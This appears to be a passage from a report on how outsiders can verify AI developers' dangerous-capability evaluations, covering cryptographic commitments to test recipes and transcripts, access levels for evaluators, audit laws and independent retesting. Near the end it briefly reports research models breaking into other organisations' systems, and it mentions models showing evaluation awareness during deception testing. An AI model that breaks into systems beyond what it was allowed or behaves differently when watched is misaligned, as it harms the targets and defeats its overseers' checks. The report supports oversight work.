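A developer can use cryptography to fix its recipe now and reveal it later. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, or fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly find another file that matches. The developer could print the recipe's fingerprint in the model report. If it later released the recipe, or gave it to investigators after an accident, anyone with the recipe could recompute the fingerprint and confirm that nobody had changed the recipe since the report.

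This would work well for OpenAI's unpublished thresholds. OpenAI could publish a fingerprint of them before testing a model and reveal the thresholds afterwards, which would prove that it had not adjusted them to fit the results. It would need to add a long random string to the file before computing the fingerprint, because otherwise an outsider could compute the fingerprint of every likely threshold from 0% to 100% and see which one matched.

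A single fingerprint can also cover all 1,000 transcripts. The developer computes a fingerprint for each transcript, then one for each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one remains, which it publishes. If an auditor then asks for transcript 417, the developer provides it along with about ten intermediate fingerprints, enough to confirm that the transcript belonged to the original set. The developer can't substitute a cleaner version after learning which transcript the auditor wants.

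None of this proves that the recipe was good or that the developer used it. A developer could delete embarrassing transcripts before computing the fingerprint. Some recipes, especially in biology, may never be safe to publish, so their fingerprints would be useful only to a trusted body.

More ambitious tools could address some of these gaps. Secure enclaves are protected computing environments in which an evaluator's test could run on a developer's model without exposing either side's secrets. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) stress that evaluators have secrets too, such as test questions they don't want developers to see. Zero-knowledge proofs could show that a score came from a particular computation without revealing its inputs. But in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability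 Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) think that such tools must become more efficient and less burdensome before anyone can rely on them at scale. Enclaves, for example, still require all the parties to be online at the same time.

### Regulators, auditors and levels of access

Governments can require developers to show outsiders what they won't publish. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law, signed in July, that will require the largest AI developers to commission independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries. If the auditors check only whether a company followed its own policy, a company with a vague policy on elicitation could pass easily. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further on access by requiring signatories to give qualified outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. As Charnock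 and colleagues point out, it doesn't specify what that means in practice.

They propose three levels, which they think correspond to the Code's different standards:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the answers | Minimal | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to each token | Substantial | Large gains in ability |
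| AL3 | Full access to the model's internals, including the ability to fine-tune it | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the test results |

Charnock and colleagues treat time separately. Evaluators' access before release currently ranges from none to more than 20 business days, and two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

AL1 would be enough to try new prompts or a better scaffold. To check whether the fine-tuning was weak, an evaluator would need AL3 or a developer willing to run the training for it. METR's gpt-oss review doesn't fit any of the levels, because METR received substantial information but apparently no access to the model, so it could criticise the plan but not try out its own suggestions. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, gives evaluation awareness as another reason for evaluators to examine a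 model's internals as well as its answers.

Wider access carries risks. An evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another, and thieves may find the evaluator an easier target than the developer. METR's *Updates* lists two security incidents that METR disclosed in August. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing safeguards from other industries, such as supervised reading rooms and accounts that expire automatically. A reading room would work well for prompts and scaffold code, which an expert can assess without taking a copy.

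Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) objects in its title that access alone doesn't settle anything. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect companies more than the public. The gpt-oss review partly supports the Brookings objection. METR received confidential material and met with the researchers, but still did not get the thresholds. The access did produce evidence, though, because METR published specific criticisms and recorded what OpenAI did about each.

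### Testing the model again

Outsiders can also try to beat the developer's score without seeing its recipe. Suppose the developer in the invented disclosure solved 6 of its 50 hacking tasks after 400 hours of staff time, and an outside team solved 20 of them in a week with the same model and token budget. Readers could conclude that the developer had under-elicited its model without seeing the recipe. Google's researchers used Naptime to beat Meta's results in much the same way.

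For the comparison to be fair, the outside team must use the same model version and grading, and must not find the answers online. A gain that took the outside team 4,000 hours would be weak evidence about the developer's competence, though it would still matter for threats from states. If outsiders succeed a year later with a scaffold that didn't exist at the time of the test, the developer may have done its work well, but its estimate of the danger is still out of date.

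Failure by one outside team proves much less, which is the main argument for inviting many. Suppose each team has a 10% chance of finding an important improvement that the developer missed. One team will probably miss it too, but there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 teams will find it. This calculation is the pass@k formula with teams in place of attempts, and it also assumes independence. Teams that read the same papers and use the same tools are not independent, so 20 failures may provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent ones. A prize for beating the developer's score could attract people with unusual skills, and would cost little if nobody won.

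Outsiders can run this kind of test on gpt-oss because its weights are public, and its basic scaffolds are an obvious place to look for quick gains. Repeating the fine-tuning is harder because OpenAI did not release its fine-tuned versions, and few outsiders could match the computing budget it assumed for an attacker. For models that run only on a company's servers, outsiders also need a version without safeguards and continued access to the tested version after the company replaces it.

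Outsiders cannot retest a model that a company keeps internal. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz makes this complaint about recent incidents in which research models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems. The companies reported the incidents themselves, but outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify them. Elicitation results for such models have the same problem, and only an evaluator with access from the company can check them independently.
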